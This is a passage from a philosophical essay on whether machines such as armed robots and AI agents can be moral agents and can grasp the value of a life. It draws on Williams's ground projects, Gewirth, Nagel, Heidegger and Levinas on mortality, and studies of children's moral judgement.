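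On Floridi and Sanders' account, a weapon that killed a surrendering soldier could be the source of an evil even if it did not understand what it had done. Skerker and colleagues could accept this without changing their argument, because they deny only that the weapon can have duties and understand the value of a life. Floridi and Sanders do not claim that it can, and they use "moral agent" for a much larger class of things, which also includes animals and organisations.

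Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, quote an argument for leaving minds out of moral agency, which is that nobody has guaranteed access to another being's mental states, so in practice people judge one another by what they can observe. But a doctor also judges a patient's pain by what she can observe, and it does not follow that the pain consists of groaning and a raised pulse. Behdadi and Munthe note that someone could keep the usual idea of a moral agent and treat a machine as if it had a mind whenever it behaved as though it did.

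### The objections of Johnson and Himma

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, defends a more demanding idea of agency. According to Behdadi and Munthe, she holds that a moral agent must use its body to cause an event of some moral importance, and that the event's direct cause must be an internal state of beliefs, desires and other attitudes that gives the agent a reason to act. Johnson thinks computers only behave, rather than act, because they have no such states. Behdadi and Munthe reply that the abilities she describes, such as forming goals and weighing facts, do not seem to require consciousness. If so, Semler's robot might satisfy her conditions, but the insulin pump probably would not.

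Johnson also objects that computers will always be products of human decisions, however independently they behave, and that any purposes they have come from their designers. Floridi and Sanders answer that genes and education also program human beings in a sense. Large teams write software, often using parts whose origin nobody has checked, so a program may not carry out any one person's intention. Johnson could say that people build a machine for a purpose, whereas a child is not a tool. But a couple may have a child to have an heir for the farm, and the child still grows up to make her own decisions.

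Design may matter more for the designer's responsibility than for the machine's agency. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers. They ask whether a program could change itself so much that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. According to Behdadi and Munthe, Grodzinsky and her colleagues answer that the designer remains responsible even when nobody can find the original intentions in the program any longer.

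Kenneth Himma agrees with Johnson that agency requires mental states. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), he adds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in clear cases. The pump meets none of these conditions. Himma also thinks moral agents must be conscious, but he allows that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might be. Unlike Johnson, he therefore does not treat being manufactured as the obstacle.

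Himma ties moral agency to being accountable for what one does, so when Floridi and Sanders call the pump accountable, they and Himma are partly using the word in different senses. Semler's thesis draws a related distinction between agents whose actions can be morally wrong and agents who are also responsible for them. Semler requires more of even the first kind than Floridi and Sanders do, and argues that existing AI systems are far from meeting those requirements.

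### Asking how to treat machines

Behdadi and Munthe conclude that many people in this debate use "moral agent" to mean different things, and that settling which use is correct would not help anyone decide what to do with a machine. They propose asking instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally involve moral agents, such as assigning responsibility. A hospital might ask whether a diagnostic computer should have to justify its advice, whether a doctor may rely on that advice, and who should apologise to a patient when it is wrong. The answers might change as the machine learned, just as parents expect more of a child as she grows up.

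They also suggest that, when in doubt, it would be better to wrongly count something as a moral agent than to wrongly exclude it. This is not obviously the safer mistake with weapons. If an army treated a robot as the agent responsible for killing a prisoner, the officer who sent it might escape blame.

Asking other questions instead does not always remove the need to ask about understanding. An officer deciding whether to send an armed robot to a trench where men may surrender can ask whether it would recognise a surrender and who would be responsible for a mistake. But if someone objects that the robot would spare the men without knowing why it should, she has to decide whether that matters, and for that she needs some idea of what understanding the robot would lack.

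Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge a further difficulty, which they call the demarcation problem. There may be no condition that admits everyone who belongs in a moral practice and excludes every machine. If only beings with a felt sense of their own mortality could make decisions about life and death, some eighteen-year-old soldiers might not qualify. If the condition were Hills's six abilities, the nurse who could only say "You can't do that to him" might fail it while a well-read chatbot passed.

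## Whether valuing other lives depends on having projects of one's own

Skerker and colleagues think adults learn what a life is worth partly through projects they have chosen, worked for and might fail at. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already given projects a central place in a person's life, but he was asking what gives anyone a reason to go on living.

### Reasons to go on living

Suppose a fifty-eight-year-old woman called Ruth teaches the piano, is bringing up her grandson, and has spent twelve years compiling a dictionary of her grandmother's dialect, which only a few dozen old people still speak. She then learns that she has an illness whose treatment will be long and painful, and asks herself whether she wants to go through with it.

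Many of Ruth's desires cannot help her decide whether to have the treatment. She wants to eat when she is hungry and to have a bad tooth filled, but only if she is going to be alive. Williams called such desires conditional. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of someone who hopes to go on wearing youthful clothes into his nineties. That hope gives him no reason to live that long. Ruth also wants to finish the dictionary and to see her grandson grow up. These desires lead her to choose the treatment, so they do not depend on the assumption that she will be alive. Williams called them categorical desires.

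A ground project is a commitment that gives a person such desires. Most people have several, and Williams thought that only losing all or most of them would take the meaning out of a life. If a fire destroyed Ruth's notes, she would still have her grandson. Williams used "project" broadly enough to include relationships, as Scripter (2024) points out in *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living*, though the philosopher Susan Wolf objects that people do not take on relationships as tasks to complete. Skerker and colleagues require less than a ground project. A man may partly define himself by the house he is building without needing it as a reason to stay alive.

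Harry Frankfurt, whom Scripter also discusses, thought that Williams "has it backward", and that people look for worthwhile projects because they are going to go on living and want to avoid boredom. We can see that a man who fights off an attacker has a reason to do so without asking about his projects. Williams had conceded that humanity would wither if the drive to stay alive were not stronger than people's reasons for staying alive. But once Ruth seriously asks why she should face the treatment, "I want to be alive" is not much of an answer unless she wants to be alive for something, even if it is only the hope of wanting things again.

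Williams may be right about Ruth, who has asked the question, and Frankfurt may be right about the many people who never ask it. Frankfurt's point matters more for the infantryman facing a man with raised hands. The infantryman can see that the man does not want to die, even if he doesn't know whether the man has a project, such as a dictionary, to finish.

### From one life to another

Suppose Ruth knows what her own life is worth to her. She might use that knowledge to understand the value of other lives, whether by imagination, by consistency, or by coming to see herself as one person among many.

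Skerker and colleagues rely on imagination, which lets Ruth compare what another person would lose with her own unfinished dictionary. She does not have to share the other person's tastes. She may think that a man whose life revolves around a football club is wasting it, and still see that the club matters to him roughly as the dictionary matters to her. To make this comparison, she needs projects, feelings about them, and enough imagination to allow for differences. A machine that felt nothing could not make it, though one with feelings and projects perhaps could. Imagination does not give Ruth an obligation to spare the other person, which the appeals to consistency are meant to establish.

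The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made such an appeal in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In Ruth's case, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ruth acts for a purpose, such as finishing the dictionary, so she regards that purpose as good.
2. She cannot act for any purpose without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so she must regard these as necessary.
3. She must therefore claim a right to them, because otherwise she would have to accept that other people may take them away.
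4. Her only ground for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents with purposes have the same ground, so she contradicts herself unless she grants them the same right.

The argument works with any purpose, even posting a letter, so it does not require a ground project and does not appear to require feeling. A machine that had purposes and regarded them as good could take every step. A machine without purposes could check the logic, but it would have made no claim on its own behalf that it then had to be consistent with.

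The third step is the weakest. Ruth needs her freedom and wants other people to leave her alone, but she can want this without claiming that they have a duty to do so. Williams himself raised this objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A ruthless man could want nobody to interfere with him, expect others to want the same, and still interfere with them whenever it suited him, without contradicting himself.

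Christine Korsgaard, who develops Kant's ethics, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people act under practical identities, which are somewhat like personal projects. These are descriptions, such as "teacher" or "grandmother", under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. A teacher could give up teaching, but without any practical identity she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs one because she is a human being who reflects on what to do. Korsgaard concludes that in valuing any of her identities, the teacher must also value her own humanity.

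To extend this to other people, Korsgaard argues that reasons are not private. If a neighbour asks Ruth to stop playing the piano at midnight, she cannot help hearing his words as a reason, and in Korsgaard's view this already gives him some standing with her. A critic could reply that Ruth may understand his reason without accepting it as one for her, just as a poker player understands why her opponent wants her to fold. A machine could follow Korsgaard's argument only if it had an identity that it valued and could step back from, and being able to describe itself as a helpful assistant would not be enough.

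Thomas Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts from the idea that one is, in Korsgaard's summary, "one person among others who are equally real". If Ruth's treatment hurts, she has a reason to want the pain to stop. Described impersonally, someone is in pain and there is a reason for it to stop. If she thought the reason disappeared when a stranger was in pain, she would be treating herself as more real than him. Thomas's *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* describes Nagel's argument as an attempt to show that someone who refuses to be moved by moral considerations is implicitly committed to solipsism, the belief that he is the only conscious being.

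The philosopher Adrian Piper doubts that Nagel's argument establishes this much. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she points out that a person might regard others as fully real, and feel strong sympathy for them, without ever thinking of herself as merely "someone". Such a person avoids solipsism without reaching Nagel's impersonal principle.

Nagel later weakened his claim in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he wrote that anyone has a reason to want a stranger's headache to stop, but that a stranger's strong desire to climb Kilimanjaro does not give everyone a reason to want him to climb it. Pain gives other people reasons more directly than ambitions do. Ruth's neighbours have a strong reason not to kill her, and it does not seem to depend on whether they have any reason to want a dictionary of her grandmother's dialect.

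A machine with nothing at stake could easily follow part of Nagel's argument. It could describe everyone's situation impersonally, with no temptation to make an exception for itself, and conclude that if Ruth's pain counts, so does the stranger's. But Ruth knows from her own case that pain counts, and the machine would have to learn this some other way.

### A climber, a lifeguard and a newborn

Suppose a mountaineer has spent twenty years trying to reach one summit and has lost his marriage over it. On the last ridge he passes a stranger who has collapsed from exhaustion and whom he could still help down. He climbs on, because turning back would mean losing his last chance. He has chosen this project over others, worked for it and suffered failures. He may also know exactly what the stranger is losing, since the stranger wanted to reach the same summit. But he doesn't care enough to stop,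 so having a project is not sufficient for valuing other lives in the way morality requires.

Skerker and colleagues could accept this, because they say only that projects are needed for valuing other lives. But the mountaineer might have stopped if he had cared less about the summit, and some critics of Williams go further and worry that a ground project could be murderous. Williams used ground projects to argue that living for ever would become tedious. He also used them to limit what morality may demand, since he thought it too much to ask people to give up the things that make their lives worth living. On his account, a person's projects can conflict with the claims of other people, whereas Skerker and colleagues make projects part of how people come to appreciate those claims.

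The earlier case of the man in despair who jumps into a river to save a child casts doubt on whether an agent must value its own life before it can value the lives of others. A lifeguard might likewise lose all interest in her own life but still watch the water all day and swim out when a boy gets into difficulty.

One could say that protecting swimmers is her ground project. Williams would have allowed this, because he thought ground projects can be altruistic and can even require self-sacrifice, as *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of Piper's book, explains. But this reply makes her concern for the boy part of her project, so she cannot have learned it by first valuing a project of her own. If a project can consist of caring about other people, that might be an agent's first project. A machine whose only lasting aim was to keep people alive would then have the right kind of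 project, if it could have projects at all.

Like the man in despair, the lifeguard may remember what her life once meant to her. Scripter takes a similar experience from the Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka. People whose plans have collapsed sometimes feel an unexpected joy at being alive, which suggests that they can find life good when they have nothing in particular to live for. But they too once had plans, so memory might explain their joy. Almost every adult has cared about something, so no ordinary adult's case can show that a person could value other lives without ever having had a project. For the same reason, the fact that people who value other lives have had projects is weak evidence that they needed them to do so.

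The newborn is a harder case for the claim about projects. Suppose a soldier searching an empty house finds a baby in a drawer. It has no plans, no sense of who it is and no categorical desires, so he could not grasp the value of its life by asking which of its projects his bullet would end. Yet killing it would be among the worst things he could do. This can't be only because of the projects it will have when it grows up, since he would still have no right to shoot it if the army doctor told him that it had an untreatable heart defect and would die within a month.

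Skerker and colleagues say in a footnote that babies might have rights because of their natural properties, although they cannot enter into agreements. Such rights may explain why the soldier must not shoot, but not how he understands the value of a life that contains no projects. If he can understand it without comparing projects, an agent could grasp the value of at least some lives in another way.

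The baby is also a problem for Gewirth's argument. A newborn is not yet an agent with purposes, and he thought such beings have rights in proportion to how closely they approach agency, so the baby seems to have a weaker claim than the soldier. Nagel's argument does better because a baby's pain is as real as anyone's, but it would still need a reason why killing a baby painlessly is wrong.

### Whether an agent without feeling could have projects

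Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system could have something very like projects without feeling anything. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good counts as a person. A conception of the good is a view of what would make one's life go well. It includes ends one wants for their own sake, attachments to other people, and an outlook that explains why these matter. Ruth's would include the dictionary, the boy and perhaps her religion.

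To have the capacity, an agent must be able to form, revise and pursue such a conception. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a system could form and revise one by composing and amending a stable description of its values, goals and attachments. It would pursue the conception if it reliably acted on it in a wide range of circumstances. They compare such a system to an artist who devotes herself to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, and to an altruist who wants only to relieve other people's suffering. Neither aims at any feeling of their own, so a system without feelings could have the same aims.

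The example of the artist gives the argument only limited support, because the artist has feelings. She isn't trying to be happy, but she is presumably miserable when a painting fails, and that misery may be part of what makes painting her project instead of a habit. Semler's example of Thea and the whiteboard marker has the same limitation, since Thea can feel too.

A critic might also say that nothing can go well or badly for a system without feelings, just as showing a profit is not good for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes the disputed theory that only felt experience can make a life better or worse. On other theories, achieving one's ends is good in itself, so a system devoted to science could benefit from money to buy computing power, or from the freedom to choose its own research. If the critic objects that the system would feel nothing about these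 benefits, they answer that an end can fit an agent's values without stirring emotion. They add that if an agent can explain and revise its own ends, it would be paternalistic to tell it that those ends are not really good for it.

But one can be paternalistic only towards someone who has a view of their own good, and the critic doubts that the system has one. Rawls left disputed theories of the mind out of his definition so that citizens who disagreed about them could still share political institutions. That may be a good reason not to make voters prove they are conscious, but it does not show what a machine understands when it says its research matters to it.

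Besides appealing to Rawls's neutrality, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that valuing other people is more than having warm feelings towards them, and that a system could value people by reliably giving weight to their well-being in its decisions. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, similarly argues that autonomy could give a being moral standing even if nothing were good or bad for it, but acknowledges that on some plausible views an autonomous being would have to be conscious.

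Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that present AI agents, which combine a language model with software for memory, planning and tool use, have the capacities that Rawls described. They think engineers would have to build these capacities deliberately. A system that had them would also have to last, because a program that ran for a few minutes might conceivably feel something but could hardly form a view of how its life should go and live by it.

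Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, make a bolder claim about desire. They discuss agents that other researchers built from a language model and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept a written record of its observations, drew general conclusions from them and planned each day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their answers in its plans.

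On the theory of desire Semler relies on, the agent wanted a party, because its goal combined with its beliefs to produce this activity. Other philosophers say a being has whatever desires best explain its behaviour, and this agent's conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. The main exception is the theory that defines desire by pleasure, on which an agent that could feel no pleasure would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject this theory partly because they can conceive of an agent that acts from duty and gets no pleasure from it.

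If the agent did want the party, its desire might count as categorical, since having to organise the party would give it a reason to keep running until Valentine's Day. But if wanting to hold one party is enough, a desire can be categorical and still be much slighter than Ruth's attachment to her grandson. We would not expect the agent to learn from a cancelled party what a man loses when he dies.

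The philosopher Walter Veit grants for the sake of argument that an AI without consciousness could have preferences, but denies that satisfying them would do it any good. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, he points out that an orchid is no better off for being loved, even though being loved may be a good thing in a life. If Veit is right, the Smallville agent could have wanted a party and lost nothing when nobody came. It would have a purpose, which is all Gewirth's argument requires at the start, but it would have no loss of its own from which to imagine anyone else's.

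### An assigned goal and a commitment

Imagine that Ruth dies before finishing the dictionary, and a university sets up an AI agent to complete it. For ten years the agent telephones the last speakers, records their words and corrects her entries. A critic could say that the agent has a task but no commitment to it. Ruth chose to spend her evenings on the dictionary and could have dropped it. The agent works on it because somebody typed in a goal. If somebody replaced "dictionary" with "railway timetable" in that goal, the agent would spend the next ten years on timetables and would not miss the dictionary.

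Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider the objection that a system is not the author of its values because it gets them from training. They reply that upbringing also narrows the range of lives that people find appealing, and that Rawls did not conclude from this that people have no conception of the good. People do not choose their relatives, the dialect they hear as children or their temperament. They can still revise what their parents taught them, sometimes with great effort, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason to think that a machine could not do the same.

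They are right that an outside cause does not disqualify a commitment, since every human commitment has one. The critic would do better to ask what the agent does with its goal. The philosopher Monika Betzler, whom Scripter cites, says that a project gives a life coherence, sets standards for doing well or badly, involves ends pursued for their own sake, and helps make a person who they are. The dictionary agent might keep to high standards and still not fit the rest of this description, if it never asked whether the dictionary was worth making and nothing else it did depended on the answer.

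To look for signs of more than this, the university might tell the agent that the last speakers have begun to find its calls distressing. An agent that was only carrying out a task would keep calling until someone changed its instructions. An agent with a commitment might argue that the work was nearly done, find a gentler way to do it, or decide that the speakers' peace mattered more than the missing words. If it stopped, it might store the recordings carefully and try to interest another university in them.

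Skerker and colleagues could say that the agent still did not mind giving up the dictionary, because it felt nothing, whereas Ruth would have minded very much. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that feeling is only the human way of holding on to what one values, and that the agent has another way. Their answer would make the dictionary the agent's own project, but it would not explain why the agent stopped calling. To stop, the agent had to give weight to the speakers as well as to the dictionary. The mountaineer cared a great deal about his summit but did not give such weight to the stranger on the ridge.

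## Whether valuing other lives depends on knowing that one will die

Besides projects, Skerker and colleagues trace the appreciation of life to a sense of one's own mortality. "Mortality" can mean at least five things here, and an agent can have some of them without the others:

- being able to die, as a newborn baby is
- believing that one will die
- feeling that one will die, and not merely believing it
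- fearing death
- having limited time in which to choose what to do

In Leo Tolstoy's story *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* (1886), Ivan, a judge, has believed since his schooldays that all men are mortal. He thinks it quite right that Caius, the example in his logic textbook, should die. But Caius never had the striped leather ball whose smell Ivan loved as a boy, so the rule does not seem to Ivan to apply to him. Only a painful illness makes him feel that it does. Feeling that one will die is also different from fearing death, since an old nun may feel every evening that her death is near and be calm about it. Limited time can also force a choice without any thought of death, as when a tourist with one evening in Lisbon has to choose between two concerts.

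Jonas and Froese require only that a being can die, because they are asking what it has to lose. Skerker and colleagues require a feeling about death. They write that a weapon cannot fear death, but they cannot make fear a requirement, because the nun does not fear death and is surely a duty-bearer.

Some arguments about mortality explain why people value their own lives, while others explain why they respect other people's lives. Only the second kind could show that a machine that will never die cannot understand why it should spare the man in the trench.

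### Facing one's own death

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger thought that people usually avoid facing their own death by talking as if death only happened to people in general, much as Ivan does with Caius. Nobody can take over a woman's dying the way a colleague can take over her shift. If she accepts this, she may stop living as others expect and decide for herself what to do with her life. Heidegger called this attitude being-toward-death. Yacobi's *The Ontological Barrier of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that it means living in the light of one's death, not just knowing that one will die. Heidegger distinguished it from fear, because he thought that treating death as one more frightening event was another way of avoiding it.

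This is mainly about a person's relation to her own life. Heidegger adds that facing her own death helps her understand what is possible for other people, but he says little to support this. Facing death can also make someone more selfish. The mountaineer who left a stranger on the ridge may have thought hard about his own death and climbed on because he knew he would not get another chance.

Yacobi applies Heidegger's idea to AI, arguing that no improvement in programming could make a machine aware of mortality. Yacobi concludes that AI should not replace people in tasks that require ethical or judicial judgement, and warns that a highly intelligent AI might do harm out of indifference. But Yacobi also says that AI lacks emotional intelligence, which could by itself explain the indifference. To show that mortality matters too, Yacobi would need to explain why an agent that cannot face its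 own death must be indifferent to other people's deaths.

In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, knowing that everyone dies seems to help the servant Gerasim care for his master, while Ivan's terror of death makes him think mostly of himself. Gerasim, who is young and healthy, sits up at night supporting the sick man's legs. He does it gladly because everyone will die, so he may as well take a little trouble, and partly because he expects to be in the same position one day. Ivan is terrified for weeks, and for much of that time he resents his wife for being healthy. He feels sorry for his family only near the very end, when his son kisses his hand and cries.

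### The Makropulos case

In his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams asked whether it would be good never to die. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about a singer, Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir that stops her ageing for three hundred years. In Williams's telling, she stopped ageing at 42 and is now 342. Nothing interests her any more, and she refuses a second dose and dies.

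Williams argued that an endless life would go wrong in one of two ways. If Elina keeps the same character, she will eventually finish her ground projects or tire of them, and then have no reason to go on. If her character changes enough to give her new projects, it is unclear why she should now look forward to a life that will satisfy someone so different. The argument requires only that a life should end before it becomes tedious, not that the person know, feel or fear that it will end. It concerns what her life is worth to her.

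The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures exhaust themselves, according to a 2020 summary on the philosophy website Against Professional Philosophy. A man who has swum across a lake to prove that he can has no need to prove it again. But he may enjoy swimming there every summer, as long as he does not do it all day. Fischer saw no reason why such repeatable pleasures should ever run out. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, that some people with an unusual psychology might enjoy living for ever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

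Elina is also indifferent to other people, and hardly reacts when a young man kills himself for love of her. Her story could therefore still seem to support Skerker and colleagues, but she is not immortal in the strict sense. Fischer (2022) points out in *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life* that nothing in the play suggests the elixir would protect her from an accident or a murderer. He borrows a distinction between "medical" immortality, which rules out death from disease and ageing, and "true" immortality, which rules out death from any cause. He reports one estimate that a medically immortal person would live for about six thousand years on average.

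Elina has also come looking for the formula because her three hundred years are nearly over and she is afraid to die. The young man's death still means nothing to her, even though she knows and feels that she can die herself. Her long life may have made her cold, but knowing that it will end has not changed that.

### Courage, famine and Homer's gods

Martha Nussbaum's argument is more relevant to the question because it concerns how people treat each other. In a chapter of *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) that develops ideas about death from her 1989 article on the Roman poet Lucretius, she argued that removing mortality would bring about "the death of value as we know it". In her view, courage is a way of acting in the face of death, and justice and generosity are about sharing out food and other things people need to survive. She also argued that if children could survive without parents,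 family love would become optional and playful, like relationships among Homer's gods.

Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, replies that a person can show courage when facing terrible pain, disfigurement or separation from loved ones, and that children who could not die would still need parents to protect them from injury and suffering. Fischer adds a light-hearted example in which philosophers with unlimited time to publish in a leading journal could be rejected endlessly, and would find it humiliating to have lived that long and published only one paper.

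Nussbaum had herself allowed for dangers other than death. She wrote that courage requires "the risk of death or of serious damage" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). Ferrero says in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* (2015) that she retracted her claim about mortality in 1999 and again in 2013.

Even without Fischer's reply, most of her examples do not require the agent to be mortal. Suppose an official who cannot die is distributing grain in a famine. Fairness matters because the people in the queue could starve. Similarly, parents have to feed a baby because the baby could die, whether or not the parents could. Courage is the exception, because it requires some danger to the agent. But the infantryman does not need courage to understand why he should spare a surrendering man.

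Homer's gods can also be serious. In the *Iliad*, the sea goddess Thetis mourns her mortal son Achilles before he is dead because she knows he will die young. She understands what his death will be, though she cannot die herself. She also brings him the armour he wears to kill Hector, whose mother will mourn just as bitterly. If Thetis gives Hector's life too little weight, it is not because she doesn't know what it is to lose a son.

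### Scarce time

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people have to decide what is worth doing because they cannot do everything before they die. Someone with forty years left who learns the violin may never learn Russian. He doubts that people would be guided by values at all if their time were unlimited. In *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, a conversation with Marshall, he says that both the fact of death and people's knowledge of it shape what they care about. His argument therefore requires that people have limited time and know it, but not that they fear death.

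Scheffler also argues that ideas such as harm, danger and loss get much of their meaning from death. Ferrero answers that pain would still hurt an immortal being, and that friends could still disappoint or betray it. What matters for choice is that opportunities are scarce, which they could be even in an endless life. If two old friends are getting married on the same afternoon in different cities, a woman who will live for ever can still attend only one of the weddings, and she will never get another chance to attend the other.

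Scheffler also argues that a life needs a beginning, a middle and an end. Ferrero accepts that people make sense of parts of their lives as stories, but doubts that a whole life has to be one story. Even a story can reach a resolution without stopping, as music can resolve one harmony after another and keep going. Thomas Nagel, whom Fischer quotes, suspects that "we would manage" if we were immortal, and thinks we might go from one quest or discovery to the next.

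Even if Scheffler is right that beings with unlimited time would not value anything, they might still be able to recognise the value of a human life, because he uses "valuing" in a demanding sense. To value something, on his account, is to believe it valuable, to be open to feelings about it, and to see it as giving reasons for action. Nagel, reviewing Scheffler's later book *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books, stresses that this involves a special attachment. A woman who values her friendship with her neighbour has reasons to help him that she does not have to help everyone else. She can see that other people's friendships are just as valuable without valuing them in this way. Scheffler writes that there is "no limit to the number of things whose value one can recognise".

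The infantryman has never met the man in front of him and is not attached to him. He only has to recognise that the man's life has value and that this gives him a reason not to shoot. So Scheffler's argument might show that an immortal being would have no close friends, but not that it would have to be indifferent to strangers' lives. A defender of the argument could reply that a being that had never valued anything would not recognise value. But then the being would only have to value something, and Ferrero's example of the missed wedding suggests that an immortal being could.

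Another of Scheffler's ideas even suggests the opposite of what Skerker and colleagues need. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so that nobody dies early but no new people are born. He expects that many people would then lose confidence in the worth of what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for instance, might wonder whom her work was for. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he argues that our confidence in our values depends far more on other people surviving us than on our own survival. If so, the researcher's own projects get part of their value from other people's lives, and she does not have to value her own life before she can value theirs.

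### The other person's death

Heidegger argued that a person can be present at someone else's death but cannot experience it, and so must understand death from her own case. His former student Emmanuel Levinas replied in lectures from 1975 and 1976, later published in *God, Death, and Time*, that the death of the other person comes first. On his view, a man who meets someone defenceless finds himself responsible for her before he has thought about his own end. He is troubled that she might die and that he might be to blame. Levinas had written in *Totality and Infinity* (1961) that to see another person's face is already to meet the command not to kill.

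Levinas writes about respect for another person's life, so his view bears directly on what a machine could understand. If he is right, Skerker and colleagues are wrong to say that an agent must first feel the significance of its own life. The infantryman can look at the frightened man and see that he must not shoot, without first thinking of his own death. But a critic could accept Levinas's description of this experience and explain it differently. Perhaps the infantryman responds so quickly only because he learned years ago what death would mean for him, just as a fluent reader no longer notices the letters.

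Levinas might not have credited a machine with this response either. In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), he wrote that only a being that eats can be there for others. Giving someone bread means more when the giver is hungry and would have enjoyed it. A machine that needs and enjoys nothing cannot make that sacrifice. But an immortal being might get hungry and enjoy food, so this condition concerns need and feeling, not death.

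### An immortal among mortals

The case of the woman who could not die and watched her cathedral burn can help test these views. The woman, Agnes, knows that she is immortal, and she has projects, friends and feelings. She and Peter, a mortal stonemason, have spent thirty years rebuilding the cathedral and arguing about how high the spire should be. A thief then kills Peter for his purse.

Agnes could learn several things about killing from Peter's death. Through her grief she learns that he was irreplaceable, since other masons can cut stone as well but none is the friend she misses. She also learns that the loss is irreversible. She has always had time to put things right, and had meant to apologise for something she said about the spire, but now she can't. Among his papers she finds drawings for a staircase. She could build it, but he will never climb it or see his daughter's children.

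Fischer says that a premature death is typically bad because it deprives the person of good experiences and prevents him from pursuing the projects that gave his life meaning. Agnes can understand both losses. She knows how much Peter enjoyed their evenings because she enjoyed them too, and she knows from the fire what it is to lose years of work.

However, she has never expected to die, so she does not know what it is like to lie awake dreading her own death. If Peter had been afraid before he died, she would have had to imagine his fear from her own fears, such as her fear of losing him. This is a real gap in her understanding, but it may not matter much. After minor surgery, Fischer reflected that he would have had no reason to fear the hour he spent unconscious, because he experienced nothing during it. He now thinks there is equally no reason to fear being dead, but still thinks a premature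 death can be very bad. If he is right, a person can understand what is bad about death without fearing being dead.

Agnes might also underestimate how much the thief took from Peter. He might have lived for another twenty years, which may seem short to someone who has seen many centuries. This seems a more serious danger than her lack of dread, but she can correct it simply by comparing the twenty years with Peter's life instead of her own. An adult who has seen many toys break can similarly understand why a broken one is a disaster for a three-year-old.

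Agnes could not die for anyone either. A mother who runs into a burning house may give up her life for her child, whereas Agnes could give up only her comfort. She could not think, as Gerasim does, that she will one day need the same care, so her kindness to a dying man would have to come from seeing that he needs her. These differences might make it harder for her neighbours to feel that she was one of them, but they do not show that she fails to understand what the thief did.

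She might still fail to see that a stranger's life matters as much as Peter's, just as Thetis might with Hector. But a mortal can make the same mistake, as the thief did even though he knew that he would die one day, perhaps on the gallows.

Scheffler could object that Agnes is an ordinary woman whose death has been left out of the story. He says we have little or no idea what would matter to immortal beings, so we cannot assume that friendship would. That is a fair warning, but it applies equally to any claim that immortal beings could not understand killing. Agnes also has some of the scarcity that Scheffler thinks important, because she lives among mortals and, despite her own unlimited time, had only thirty years with Peter.

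She could not have learned these things so easily if everyone were immortal. Her neighbours' mortality is therefore part of how she comes to understand killing, but she does not have to be mortal herself.

### Taking away feeling, then projects

Suppose that Agnes feels nothing, but is otherwise the same. She still plans the cathedral with Peter, gives weight to what he wants and knows that nobody can bring him back. She can explain why killing him was wrong. But she never enjoyed their evenings and does not miss them now. Semler would say that she may still understand what the thief did, but Véliz would say that she cannot. Removing her feelings puts the verdict in real doubt, because she no longer has any good experience of her own to help her understand what Peter lost.

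Making this unfeeling Agnes mortal again would not help. If a doctor told her that she had forty years to live, she would believe him and might build faster, but she still would not know what had been good about the evenings. She would not feel that she was going to die either, but that is because she lacks feeling, and the original Agnes had plenty of feeling without being mortal.

Suppose instead that Agnes gets her feelings back but has no long-term plans. She works on the cathedral only when she feels like it and never plans beyond the day. She may not understand why Peter cared so much about a staircase. But she is fond of him, misses him when he is gone and knows that he wanted to live. She has lost some of her understanding of his death but keeps the most important part.

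Williams counted relationships among a person's projects, so removing all of Agnes's projects would also remove her friendship with Peter. She would then enjoy her meals and the sunshine but care about nobody, and Peter's death might mean no more to her than the end of a pleasant afternoon. It would be much harder to say that she understood what the thief had taken from him. Telling her that she would die one day might make her afraid of losing these pleasures, but it would not make her care about Peter.

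## What studies of children, psychopathy and reminders of death show

Skerker and colleagues claim that people learn to appreciate other lives partly by coming to feel that they will die themselves. If so, that feeling should develop before, or at the same time as, an understanding of why killing is wrong. Psychologists who study moral development, psychopathy and the fear of death have mostly asked other questions, but some of their results bear on this prediction.

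### When children tell moral rules from conventions

Researchers test whether young children make moral judgements by describing small misdeeds to them. In one story, a child hits another child, which is a moral transgression. In a second, a child calls the teacher by her first name, which only breaks a convention. The researcher then asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if there were no rule against it.

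The American psychologist Judith Smetana asked preschoolers questions of this kind in 1981. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* cites more than 100 studies of preschoolers' moral judgement. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong, both at home and at school, even if parents or teachers permit it, and they give reasons such as "because it hurts". But they accept calling a teacher by her first name if she agrees. *Moral Reasoning about Aggressive Behavior in Relation to Type of Aggression* reports that children get better at making this distinction from age two and a half to four.

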